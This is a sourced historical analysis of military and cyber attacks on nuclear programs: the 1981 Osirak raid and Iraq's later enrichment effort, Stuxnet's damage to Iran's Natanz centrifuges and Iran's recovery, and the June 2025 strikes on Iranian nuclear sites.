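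Iraq also bought uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, as well as a Japanese high-speed camera and a German flash X-ray machine. The camera and X-ray machine were useful for studying implosion. Reiter cites such purchases to dispute Tamsett's claim that the raid made sensitive equipment harder to buy by drawing attention to Iraq. The purchases suggest that any such effect was weak by the late 1980s, when most of the centrifuge technology arrived.

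### From 400 scientists to 7,000

The best-known evidence that the raid caused a surge is the program's reported growth from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Reiter gives these figures, citing Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, the defector who also reported Saddam's December 1979 order to build a weapon.

Hamza gave all four numbers in an interview on 7 February 2003, recorded in a rush transcript, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). He said 400 "scientists and technologists" had been running the program and that Iraq had invested $400 million, apparently in the French reactor and the Italian laboratories. After the bombing, he said, "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment". He gave no dates for the growth and no source for the figures.

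Hamza is a weak witness for numbers like these. Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar". Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, and the former inspector Scott Ritter said Hamza had generally not been involved in weapons research. Albright, who had once written an article with him, came to think he was exaggerating his experiences, though the former CIA director James Woolsey defended him. According to Albright, Hamza did lead a theoretical group in the diffusion program in the early 1980s and ran the weapon-design effort for about six months in 1987. He would not necessarily have seen the whole program's budget in either job.

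Hamza also advocated removing Saddam, which he called the only solution in the same CNN interview, six weeks before the American invasion. Two years earlier, an interviewer for Middle East Quarterly had credited him with an estimate that as many as 12,000 people in Iraq were working on a nuclear device. Hamza did not dispute the number and explained why it was so large. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no sign that it had revived its weapons program.

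The later pair of figures does not depend on Hamza. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that Iraq had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They thought the equipment and personnel used between 1981 and 1991 might be worth $5 billion to $10 billion. David Kay had led inspections in Iraq, and he had already given the staffing figures to the US Senate in October 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Hamza, who did not escape from Iraq until 1994, may have known the totals independently or may have been repeating what inspectors had published.

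The 7,000 is a reasonable estimate for the end of the decade, and the $10 billion is the top of a rough range. Albright says only that the enrichment program cost "more than $1 billion". Much less evidence supports the 400 and the $400 million, and they don't measure the same things as the later figures. If Hamza meant the price of the French and Italian facilities, he was comparing a purchase price with ten years of spending on equipment and labor.

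The four numbers compare the program before the raid with the program almost ten years later, so even if all four are right, they don't show a surge in 1981. Albright describes the electromagnetic work from 1982 to 1987 as basic research, and the big construction contracts came after that. The program grew a great deal, but much of the growth happened long after the raid, when other causes had had time to act.

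### How close was Iraq by January 1991?

Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988, when it expected to have its own highly enriched uranium within a few years. It wanted the first weapon by the summer of 1991. By the end of 1990 it had installed only 8 of the 90 electromagnetic separators planned for Tarmiya. In their best month they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to around 4 percent, about 5 percent of the intended output by Albright's calculation. In total, the electromagnetic program made about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and almost nothing that a bomb could use.

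The program once enriched uranium to slightly over 40 percent, in 1989, but the sample weighed about 0.06 grams. Hamza told Albright that Jafar's team did this to quiet critics who complained that the program was far behind schedule. The records support Hamza here, because they show one short period of high enrichment in a single machine and none afterward.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a crash program to produce one bomb within six months. The enrichment plants were far from ready, so Iraq planned to take the highly enriched uranium out of its research reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. It had 39.5 kilograms, enriched to an average of about 84 percent. About 12 kilograms was French fuel that had survived the Israeli raid, and the rest was Soviet. Technicians would dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium, enrich part of it further in a cascade of about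 50 centrifuges, and cast it into metal.

By mid-January 1991, Iraq's extraction plant at Tuwaitha was ready to take radioactive fuel, and workers had cut the ends off one French fuel element. The American-led bombing campaign that began on 17 January destroyed the building. The centrifuges were further behind. Only about 20 of the 50 carbon-fiber rotors were good enough to use, and the trade embargo kept Iraq from buying more. The weapon designers still had to finish the explosive lenses and the neutron initiator. Several inspectors later estimated that Iraq could have completed an explosive device by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of the year. Albright calls this estimate highly uncertain. The design was about 120 centimeters across, too wide for Iraq's existing missiles, which could carry warheads 70 to 80 centimeters wide.

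Iraq's quickest way to a bomb in 1991 therefore depended on fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied openly for research reactors. The raid had not touched this material, and the secret factories had added nothing to it. Iraq may have been thinking of using safeguarded uranium even earlier. A planning document of September 1987, which inspectors seized in Baghdad, includes a calculation of how much faster Tarmiya would work if it started with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent. Iraq had 1.77 tonnes of safeguarded uranium from Italy, enriched to 2.6 percent. But the person who wrote the document denied knowing about that stock, and Iraq tried and failed to buy similar uranium abroad.

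Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb from its own uranium, if there had been no war, differ by about five years.

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay | 18 to 30 months away | Material for one bomb, from the electromagnetic plant |
| IAEA | Late 1992 at the earliest | A first device |
| Jafar, in 1990 | 1993 or 1994 | Material for one bomb, from centrifuges |
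| Albright | About the start of 1995 | Material for one bomb, from both methods |
| Head of the centrifuge program | 1997 or 1998 | 1,000 centrifuges making 10 kilograms a year |

The shortest estimate is probably too short. In 1991 inspectors assumed that the separators would soon run as designed, partly because Jafar led them to believe that his team had solved many of the problems. But the monthly progress reports they seized that September describe short circuits, failing ion sources and constant repairs. The longest estimate may be too long, since Iraqi centrifuge experts had no documents to support their pessimism, and Albright points out that they were receiving a great deal of foreign equipment just before the war.

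Reiter cites Albright as projecting enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs by 1995. In the underlying table, Iraq would have made a total of 14 kilograms by the end of 1994 and 34 kilograms by the end of 1995. At 15 kilograms per weapon, that is almost enough for one bomb by the end of 1994 and enough for two a year later. Production would then have risen quickly, to 55 kilograms a year from 1997, with nearly all of the increase coming from centrifuges.

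### What the raid changed

Betts writes in *The Osirak fallacy* that the raid may have accelerated Iraq's nuclear program, which is a stronger claim than saying it failed to delay it. Messmer (2024) calls the raid a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, which Chatham House updated on the day Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025. Both claims depend on what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed Osirak.

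Braut-Hegghammer makes the most careful case that the raid triggered a larger program. She found that Iraq's program was drifting before the attack. It also had no secure budget, according to the summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, and Saddam formally set up a weapons program only after the raid. In a passage quoted by Carpenter and Grufman, she concludes that the raid's most important effect was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

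The scientists give similar accounts. Jafar called the attack a good catalyst for enrichment, and his memoir dates the quest for nuclear weapons to the raid, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). Khadduri goes further, saying in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* that the scientists did not trust Saddam with a bomb and refused to work on one until Israel attacked.

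These men knew the program well, but they had reasons to describe their earlier work as peaceful and to blame Israel for what came later. Jafar was also in prison for most of the eighteen months before the raid, so he could not have observed the program firsthand then. His testimony is more valuable on what happened after September 1981.

Saddam's remarks from 1975 onward are considerable evidence that he wanted a bomb before the raid. The reported order of December 1979 would be the strongest evidence, but Reiter's only source for it is Hamza's book. Better evidence is Iraq's own admission that in the second half of 1979 its scientists calculated the most plutonium Osirak could make. A state interested only in research would have had little reason to do so, although the calculation doesn't prove that anyone had decided to act on it.

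Some of the technical work also predated the raid. Albright reports that Iraq had a rudimentary laser enrichment program in the 1970s and had started work related to electromagnetic separation. Hamza said that Project 182 began in the late 1970s, rather than in 1984 or 1985 as Iraq declared, though nobody seems to have confirmed his date. If he was right, Iraq wanted an uninspected reactor even while it expected to have Osirak, and Reiter's argument that the project was a reaction to the raid fails.

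Most of this is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's account. Saddam could have wanted a bomb for years without giving anyone the authority and money to build one. In 1983 the CIA wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that the raid had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Braut-Hegghammer describes a change in organization, for which the evidence is stronger. Within about six months of the attack, Iraq had a leader for the program, a choice of technology, a dedicated office and a policy of secrecy.

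The war with Iran is the main rival explanation for Iraq's secret enrichment program. It began in September 1980 and gave Saddam an obvious reason to want a decisive weapon. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012) recounts that two Iranian Phantom jets attacked the reactor site at Tuwaitha that same month. If the war and this attack had been enough to prompt the program, Iraq could have started it nine months before the Israeli raid. But it made the formal decision only in late 1981, which suggests that the Israeli raid affected the timing.

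Unlike the Iranian attack, the Israeli attack closed the plutonium route, at least until somebody agreed to rebuild the reactor. Iraq may have turned to enrichment in 1981 more because Osirak was gone than because the raid had changed Saddam's mind. American investigators in Iraq after 2003 gave roughly this explanation. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), they concluded that the destruction of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it had "compelled" a more clandestine enrichment program by the mid-1980s.

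The Iran-Iraq War is harder to separate from the program's later growth. It took money away from the program, as the Arms Control Association points out, but gave Saddam more reason to want the bomb. The war ended in August 1988, seven years after the raid. That same year, Iraq decided to build weapons and moved nearly all its nuclear work into Kamel's new ministry of military industry. Iraq gave a technical reason for the decision to build weapons, saying it thought it would soon have the material.

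The raid probably pushed Iraq into a secret enrichment program sooner than it would otherwise have started one. It is much less certain that the raid made the program as large as it was in 1990, or that it brought Iraq closer to a bomb. Iraq put in more effort after the raid, but it also had to learn a harder technology almost from scratch. Without the raid, French supervision at Osirak might have frustrated Saddam until 1985, when he would have ordered the same enrichment program. In that case, the raid brought the uranium forward by about four years. But he might have ordered the program in 1982 anyway because of the war with Iran, in which case the raid made almost no difference to the date. The evidence about what Iraq did after 1981 is not enough to tell which of these is closer to the truth.

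Iraq also achieved less than one would expect from its total spending and staff. In her book *Unclear Physics*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that weak state capacity did much to determine how far Iraq got, according to the Wilson Center's seminar summary of the same name. Albright's account describes some of the problems. Obeidi boasted to Kamel that he could enrich uranium by diffusion, but failed when Kamel asked to see it. According to Hamza, Obeidi blamed Jafar for not supporting him. Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods, but by 1991 it did not have a properly working production plant for any of them.

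### What stopped the program

Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to an embargo, a bombing campaign and inspections, which ended the program. The embargo came first. Iraq had ordered a machine for winding carbon-fiber rotors, which it needed to make centrifuges in quantity. The machine left Switzerland in February 1991 and passed through Singapore. It reached Jordan that July, but Jordan refused to send it on, and the IAEA found it there in 1995.

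The bombing in January and February 1991 destroyed most of Tuwaitha and hit Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, where construction was 80 to 90 percent complete. It missed Rashdiya, the center of the centrifuge program. The attackers knew little about what Iraq had built since 1981, and a list in the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) shows how many parts of the program came to light only after the war. Secrecy had protected some of Iraq's most promising technology from an air campaign far larger than Israel's.

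Bombing alone might therefore have left Iraq able to continue. Iraqi documents from the spring of 1991 contain plans to move parts of the crash program from Tuwaitha to Tarmiya, using new and salvaged equipment. But in April the UN Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its nuclear weapons program and let inspectors dismantle it. The first team's arrival at Tarmiya in late May ended the plan, although the inspectors didn't know about it. The IAEA accounted for all of the reactor fuel and eventually removed it from the country.

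Iraq kept hiding what it could from inspectors. After four years of inspections, it admitted the importance of Rashdiya only when Kamel defected in August 1995. It then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges. Despite this concealment, Iraq had not been able to restart production while inspectors were there, and sanctions kept it from importing what it needed. According to the Acronym Institute, the IAEA later found no indication that Iraq still had the physical means to make bomb material, although it could not rule out hidden centrifuge parts. The inspectors left in December 1998, and Iraq did not rebuild the program before the American invasion in 2003.

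The raid was not the only cause of this outcome. At most, it helped determine how far Iraq had got when the war stopped it, and the war followed Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s without the invasion, according to a seminar report from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna. Albright projected that Iraq would have had enough uranium for about 17 bombs by 2000.

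## How quickly did Iran replace the centrifuges broken by Stuxnet?

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges broken by Stuxnet within two to six months, around the start of 2010. It made its own IR-1 centrifuges by the thousand, so it could repair the damage itself, whereas Iraq could not replace Osirak because nobody would sell it another reactor. Getting the affected cascades running again took longer. Six cascades were still idle in August 2010, and Iran was not enriching with about as many machines as in mid-2009 until November. The plant's monthly output never dropped below its level before the mass breakage.

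### How the malware worked

An IR-1 rotor is a tall, thin tube that normally turns about 1,064 times a second. As it speeds up, it passes through several critical speeds at which it vibrates strongly. It can break if it spins too fast or passes through the critical speeds too often.

Stuxnet exploited both weaknesses. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes the attack based on code deciphered by the security company Symantec. For fifteen minutes the malware drove the motors toward 1,410 turns a second, a third above normal and close to the speed at which the aluminum tube flies apart. About four weeks later it slowed them toward a standstill for 50 minutes, then returned them to normal speed. The cycle repeated after another four weeks. The rotors may not have had time to reach either extreme, so an attack could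 have broken some machines and only weakened others.

The malware also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who helped decipher Stuxnet, found that it suspended the plant's own control program during an attack, which left the last normal readings in memory (*To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013). Any speed display would therefore have kept showing a normal speed, and the frozen number would not have looked suspicious because a working centrifuge should spin at a constant speed. Many accounts say Stuxnet played back recorded readings to the control room, but according to Langner only an earlier version did that.

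The earlier version of Stuxnet targeted the gas pressure in the centrifuges instead of their speed. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, dates this version to late 2007. It describes how the malware secretly closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, one of the plant's large blocks. The Institute thinks this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Langner could not tell whether it had achieved anything.

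### Did Stuxnet break the machines?

No public evidence ties the malware directly to the broken centrifuges. In a book excerpt published in *Stuxnet, Digital Weapons, and Countdown to Zero Day* (Ryssdal, 2014), the journalist Kim Zetter describes how workers lined up discarded machines near the door of the centrifuge room and inspectors scanned them to make sure no uranium was leaving inside. Cameras outside the door recorded each removal, but Iran did not have to tell the inspectors why it was replacing equipment.

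The best evidence linking Stuxnet to the breakage is in its code. The code sets the centrifuges' normal speed at 1,064 turns a second, the same figure that a government official gave the Institute for the IR-1 in mid-2008, two years before Stuxnet was publicly discovered. The highest speed it sets is close to the rotor's breaking point. Stuxnet was also much more common in Iran than elsewhere. In November 2010 the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which fits breakage in late 2009. Salehi denied that it had done any harm, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

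The evidence that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges is incomplete. Stuxnet attacked only if it found enough frequency converters, the devices that set motor speed, from two particular manufacturers. The Institute could not confirm that Natanz used them, and even the IAEA did not know which converters the plant had. Olli Heinonen, who had led the agency's inspections until earlier that year, said in Stabroek News' *Stuxnet may be part of Iran atom woes* (2010) that the malware could be one cause of the malfunctions but that there was no evidence it was. He also pointed to the weak basic design of the IR-1 centrifuge. Langner adds that nobody outside knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected.

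Stuxnet is the most likely cause of the unusual breakage, though some of the machines would have failed anyway. The main alternative explanation is bad manufacturing, because most of the visible trouble was in the plant's second module, which Iran might have built from poor parts. But poor parts do not explain why the machines took so long to fail. In March 2010, before anyone had found Stuxnet, *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010) also suggested that Iran might be moving some of the machines to another site. That could explain why cascades were disconnected, but it fits poorly with the broken equipment that the cameras recorded.

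### What broke, and when

Each module at Natanz held 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges, or 2,952 machines. The first module ran relatively well, but the second was having problems months before the mass removals. In June 2009 Iran was enriching in 12 of the second module's cascades. The other six were under vacuum, which usually means they were spinning without uranium gas. The number enriching fell to ten in August and six in November.

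Iran kept installing centrifuges in a third module during these months, which brought the plant's total to 8,692 in November 2009, although only 3,936 were enriching. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the second module's 18 cascades, a total of 1,804 machines, and was removing centrifuges from two cascades in the third. The IAEA published these figures in February but gave no reason for the changes.

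Many of the 1,804 machines in disconnected cascades may have been intact. The Institute estimates that Iran replaced about 1,000, and diplomats told reporters the number was 900 to 1,000. Heinonen thought the true number was higher, telling Zetter, "My educated guess is that 2,000 were damaged." His figure is close to the number of disconnected machines, but Zetter's excerpt does not include Heinonen's reasoning.

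Iran reinstalled centrifuges faster than it returned them to enrichment. By August 2010 it had reconnected some of the 11 cascades, but six in the module were neither enriching nor under vacuum. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) gives a total of 8,856 installed centrifuges at that point, of which only 3,772 were enriching. The total was slightly higher than in November 2009, which other Institute reports call the peak.

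The number of centrifuges enriching uranium rose to 4,816 by early November 2010, close to the roughly 4,900 of June 2009. By this measure, the recovery took about seventeen months from the first losses. A few months later, the number was about 6,000.

### How unusual was the breakage?

IR-1 centrifuges often failed without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could break in a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 machines would lose about 870 a year, so 1,000 broken machines equal roughly 14 months of normal breakage. Heinonen's figure of 2,000 would equal about 28 months.

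How abnormal this loss was depends on how quickly Iran removed the machines. If it removed all 1,000 between mid-November and the end of January, it was losing them at nearly six times the normal rate. But *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that Iran dismantled more than 10 percent of the plant's 9,000 machines over six months, between late 2009 and spring 2010. Losing 1,000 machines in six months is only a little more than twice the normal rate.

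The same choice of period affects how many failures can be attributed to Stuxnet. Ordinary wear would have broken about 175 machines in the shorter period and about 435 in the longer one, which leaves about 565 to 825 extra failures. Stuxnet's share may be higher, because these figures apply the 10 percent rate to the whole plant, and many machines in the third module were not yet spinning. Still, the usual figure of 1,000 probably includes a few hundred centrifuges that Iran would have had to replace even without the malware.

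### Why Iran could replace them quickly

Iran had never managed to run the IR-1 centrifuge reliably, so it had built a plant that could tolerate breakage. Langner describes three fast-closing valves that connected each centrifuge to the rest of its cascade. When a machine began to vibrate, the valves cut it off, and technicians could replace it while the others kept enriching. If several machines in the same stage were cut off, gas pressure there would rise and endanger the rest, so Iran added exhaust valves that released the excess into dump tanks. Official photographs from Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show a control screen with two centrifuges cut off.

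This arrangement made sense because Iran could make IR-1s faster than they broke. Stuxnet broke more centrifuges than usual, but the plant already had the equipment and routines to handle breakages. A Western diplomat quoted by Ynet, an Israeli news site, said the Iranians had "been able to quickly replace broken machines" and were working hard to keep output stable.

Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges in place at the beginning of 2008 and 8,692 in November 2009, so it was adding roughly 260 a month. At that pace, replacing 1,000 machines delayed its expansion by about four months.

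Langner says that Iran also had a large reserve, with about 4,000 centrifuges operating in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock, ready for use. By the Institute's figures for August 2010, 8,856 centrifuges were installed and 3,772 of them were enriching. The other 5,084 were probably most of the stock Langner describes. If so, the reserve was less useful than it sounds, because some of these machines belonged to the cascades that Iran had not managed to restart.

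Replacing centrifuges also did not solve the problem while the controllers were infected, because the malware could attack again about a month later. Van Dine writes in *After Stuxnet* (2017) that Iran limited the damage by shutting down cascades for months, since Stuxnet could not break machines that were not running. Some of the idle time in 2010 may therefore have been a precaution. Outside security researchers identified the malware that summer. Langner thinks cleaning the controllers was then fairly simple, as long as the engineers reprogrammed them from uninfected computers.

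It isn't clear when Iran finished replacing the centrifuges. On 16 November 2010, inspectors found that it wasn't feeding uranium into any of its cascades. Six days later it was feeding 28. The Institute wondered whether Stuxnet had caused more damage or Iran had stopped the plant to remove the malware, but Iran gave no explanation.

Materials were a more lasting constraint. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that sanctions had left Iran short of maraging steel, a very strong alloy it needed for the flexible joints in IR-1 rotors. Each replacement centrifuge used steel that Iran could have put into an additional machine.

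### Output rose while machines were breaking

Iran's production of uranium enriched to about 3.5 percent rose from 86 kilograms a month before the mass breakage to 117 during it, and to about 150 by October 2011. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes through the centrifuges. The last column of the table, monthly output divided by the number of machines enriching, is approximate because that number changed within each period.

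| Period ending | Installed | Enriching | Output per month | Output per enriching machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 86 kg | 22 g |
| January 2010 | 6,724, plus 1,804 disconnected | 3,772 | 117 kg | 31 g |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 116 kg | 31 g |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 133 kg | 28 g |
| Autumn 2011 (one year) | about 8,000 | 5,860 | about 150 kg | 26 g |

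The increase to 117 kilograms was probably real, although the figure was Iran's own estimate. Inspectors had measured only 159 of the 257 kilograms that Iran said it had produced in that period, partly because their measurement left out material still in the plant's cold traps. But Iran's estimates for the previous year had come within 5 percent of a full IAEA inventory, and the higher rate continued for the rest of 2010.

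Output could rise because most of the damage was in cascades that had already stopped producing. In November 2009, 12 cascades in the second module were not enriching, and the 11 that Iran disconnected were apparently among them. The module's other six cascades kept enriching. Across the whole plant, Iran lost only one enriching cascade between November and January.

The surviving machines also seem to have been the better ones. Albright and Walrond suggest that this is why the plant became more efficient after the attack and then less efficient as Iran brought the damaged cascades back. In the year to autumn 2011, Iran needed 5,860 machines to make 150 kilograms a month. At the previous year's efficiency, about 4,820 would have been enough. The plant was also using about 13 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of product, more than the roughly 10 Iran had expected.

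Stuxnet does not explain all of this. Albright and Walrond think the malware may have shortened the lives of machines it did not break, but they also mention aging centrifuges, problems in the newer cascades and poor manufacturing. The comparison also depends on the starting date, since output per machine in 2011 was lower than in early 2010 but higher than in November 2009. The ratio of product to uranium used in 2011 was about the same as in the summer of 2009, just before the attack on rotor speeds. Efficiency may have peaked briefly in early 2010 because Iran's worst machines were switched off.

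The lost growth is easier to see. From autumn 2009 to autumn 2010, Iran enriched with six or seven fewer cascades (about 1,000 to 1,150 fewer centrifuges) than in June 2009. If those centrifuges had worked as well as the ones still running, they would have added 370 to 430 kilograms to the year's output, or three to four months of production at the 2010 rate. That estimate is probably too high for those machines, which had been performing badly, but it leaves out any new ones Iran would have started.

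Without Stuxnet, Iran might have started up many more centrifuges. Its number of installed machines had grown steadily until November 2009, but two years later it was only about 8,000. Replacing 1,000 machines accounts for only about four of the 24 months of lost expansion. The steel shortage probably contributed to the delay, and in early 2010 Iran may also have prioritized finishing Fordow, its second enrichment plant. Nobody can say with confidence how large Natanz would have been by 2011 without the attack.

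### How much did Stuxnet delay Iran?

The Institute concluded in February 2011 that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up part of a limited supply of centrifuges. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted the Institute's judgment that Stuxnet had slowed the program at Natanz in 2010 but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. The figures fit this well if it means that the stockpile kept growing, not that it grew as fast as it could have. The Cato Institute quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), as saying that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best. It adds that Iran's stockpile grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

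In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* summarizes her reasons. The plant's performance improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. The attack taught Iran to protect its facilities better. It also led other countries to believe that the program had suffered a major setback, so Iran could make progress quietly.

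Barzashka is right that the more dramatic claims have little support. The security company Kaspersky Lab, for example, suggested a delay of five years or more. But she also says there was "no setback during that period", even though she concedes that output might otherwise have grown faster. Any growth lost to the attack would be a setback. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), intelligence agencies criticized her analysis and insisted that Stuxnet had slowed production. The agencies had an interest in saying so, since many people believe that the United States and Israel developed Stuxnet.

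The production figures are not enough to show that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran. Better computer security would have helped Iran only against later cyberattacks, and it did not prevent sabotage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. Even if other governments became complacent, sanctions were still causing a shortage of steel in Iran in October 2011. Barzashka may be right that Iran learned something useful, but it is hard to see how that outweighed the loss of more than 1,000 centrifuges and a year with a large part of the plant idle.

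Langner argues that Stuxnet was a "low-yield weapon", intended to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence, and that critics are wrong to fault it for destroying so few machines. The earlier version could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting pressure keep rising, but it monitored them closely, apparently so that it could stop in time. The later version left the plant's protection system working, although Stuxnet's makers already had the code to disable that system.

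This is good evidence about what the attackers intended, though it doesn't show how much they achieved. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back by two years and that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed it longer. The second estimate is plausible, because at 260 machines a month Iran would have needed about fifteen months to install another 4,000, even without a reserve. He also points out that Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. But he does not show how losing about 1,000 machines led to a two-year delay. Confusion among the engineers and hidden wear could have added to the delay, but public data measure neither.

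Stuxnet also didn't have the years it would have needed to wear the plant down slowly. The later version spread by itself from one computer to another, which made it easier for security companies to find. Researchers exposed it after only about a year, and in August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the attackers' servers.

Even a two-year delay to the plant would not have delayed a bomb by two years. Natanz was far too small to fuel a large power reactor, but a bomb needs much less enriched uranium. In March 2010, with 11 cascades disconnected, Albright and Walrond estimated that Iran could still turn its low-enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb in six months or less. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to almost 20 percent that February, in a smaller plant at Natanz. Stuxnet was not publicly discovered until months later, so this step was probably not a response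 to it. By November Iran had about 33 kilograms of this material. The Institute warned that a large enough stock would let Iran produce the uranium for a bomb within a month.

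## What did the June 2025 strikes destroy, and how long was recovery expected to take?

The June 2025 strikes put all three of Iran's operating enrichment plants out of action and probably wrecked most of their centrifuges, but most of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium probably survived. Forecasts of the recovery time ranged from weeks to "many years", mainly because some forecasters were estimating when Iran could restore its old plants, and others when it could have enough material for one bomb.

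Iran lost far more in the June 2025 strikes than it had to Stuxnet, which broke perhaps 1,000 centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's declared enrichment plants just before the bombing, including several types more advanced than the IR-1. Israel also attacked the centrifuge-making workshops that had let Iran replace its losses so quickly in 2010.

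### What the bombs hit

No outside inspector has seen the damage to the enrichment plants. The IAEA last visited them between 27 May and 11 June 2025, and has since had to judge their condition largely from commercial satellite images. Albright and Faragasso's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, a survey of the sites made as the war ended, relied on much the same evidence. Such images clearly show a flattened workshop, but they show only the craters above an underground hall, not the damage inside.

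The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* covers the uranium, the spare centrifuges and the people. Gaietta (2025), in *Iran’s Nuclear Programme after the 12-Day War*, gives centrifuge numbers for the two plants at Natanz. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* examines satellite images from the following month.

| Part of the program | Status after the war | Source |
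|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant | Destroyed above ground, extensively damaged below | IAEA |
| Natanz, main underground plant | Extensively damaged, probably destroyed | IAEA; Albright and Faragasso |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Probably very badly damaged; state of the halls unknown | IAEA |
| New enrichment plant declared on 12 June | Unknown | IAEA |
| Isfahan, main conversion plant | Severely damaged | Albright and Faragasso |
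| Isfahan, line for enriched uranium metal | Destroyed | Albright and Faragasso |
| Isfahan, storage tunnels | Entrances collapsed; interior unknown | Albright and Faragasso |
| Centrifuge workshops | Two buildings destroyed at Karaj; sites in Tehran and Isfahan damaged | IAEA |
| Spare centrifuges | Unknown | Arms Control Association |
| Nuclear scientists | At least 14 killed | Arms Control Association |
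| Weapons research sites | Several damaged or destroyed | Albright and Faragasso |
| Unfinished reactor at Arak | Damaged, probably destroyed | Albright and Faragasso |
| 440.9 kg of 60 percent uranium | Unknown | IAEA |
| Tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz | Surviving; not attacked | CSIS |
| Bushehr power plant, uranium mines and mills | Surviving; not attacked | Gaietta |

At Natanz, Israel destroyed the above-ground pilot building on 13 June and cut off the site's electricity. A sudden blackout can break centrifuges that are running, because they need a controlled shutdown. By Gaietta's count, about 15,000 of the roughly 18,500 machines in the main underground plant were operating, so the blackout alone would probably have spared most of the idle ones. Albright and Faragasso found two or three small craters above the halls and concluded that Israeli bombs had probably damaged the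 plant directly. The IAEA also saw signs of direct hits. American aircraft dropped at least two 30,000-pound bombs on the plant on 22 June, after which little of it probably still worked.

The damage at Fordow is harder to judge because the site lies about 80 meters inside a mountain. American aircraft dropped twelve of the same bombs there, apparently aiming at a ventilation shaft and another weak point above the halls. Reports disagree about whether the centrifuges survived. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) cites unnamed officials who told CNN that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought it "extremely unlikely" that any had survived at the bombed sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

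Some of this disagreement comes from confusing damage to the underground halls with damage to the centrifuges inside them. Officials describing the leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment said that the bombs had failed to collapse underground buildings at two sites. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that the bombs could destroy the centrifuges without collapsing the halls. Grossi's view that the centrifuges were badly damaged is more plausible, because centrifuges are very sensitive to vibration and the explosions were enormous. But the condition of the halls matters for rebuilding. Iran could install new centrifuges in an intact hall, as Gaietta says, while a collapse would end the site's use. A Pentagon agency that specializes in underground targets concluded with high confidence that the bombs had worked as designed, but it relied on modeling.

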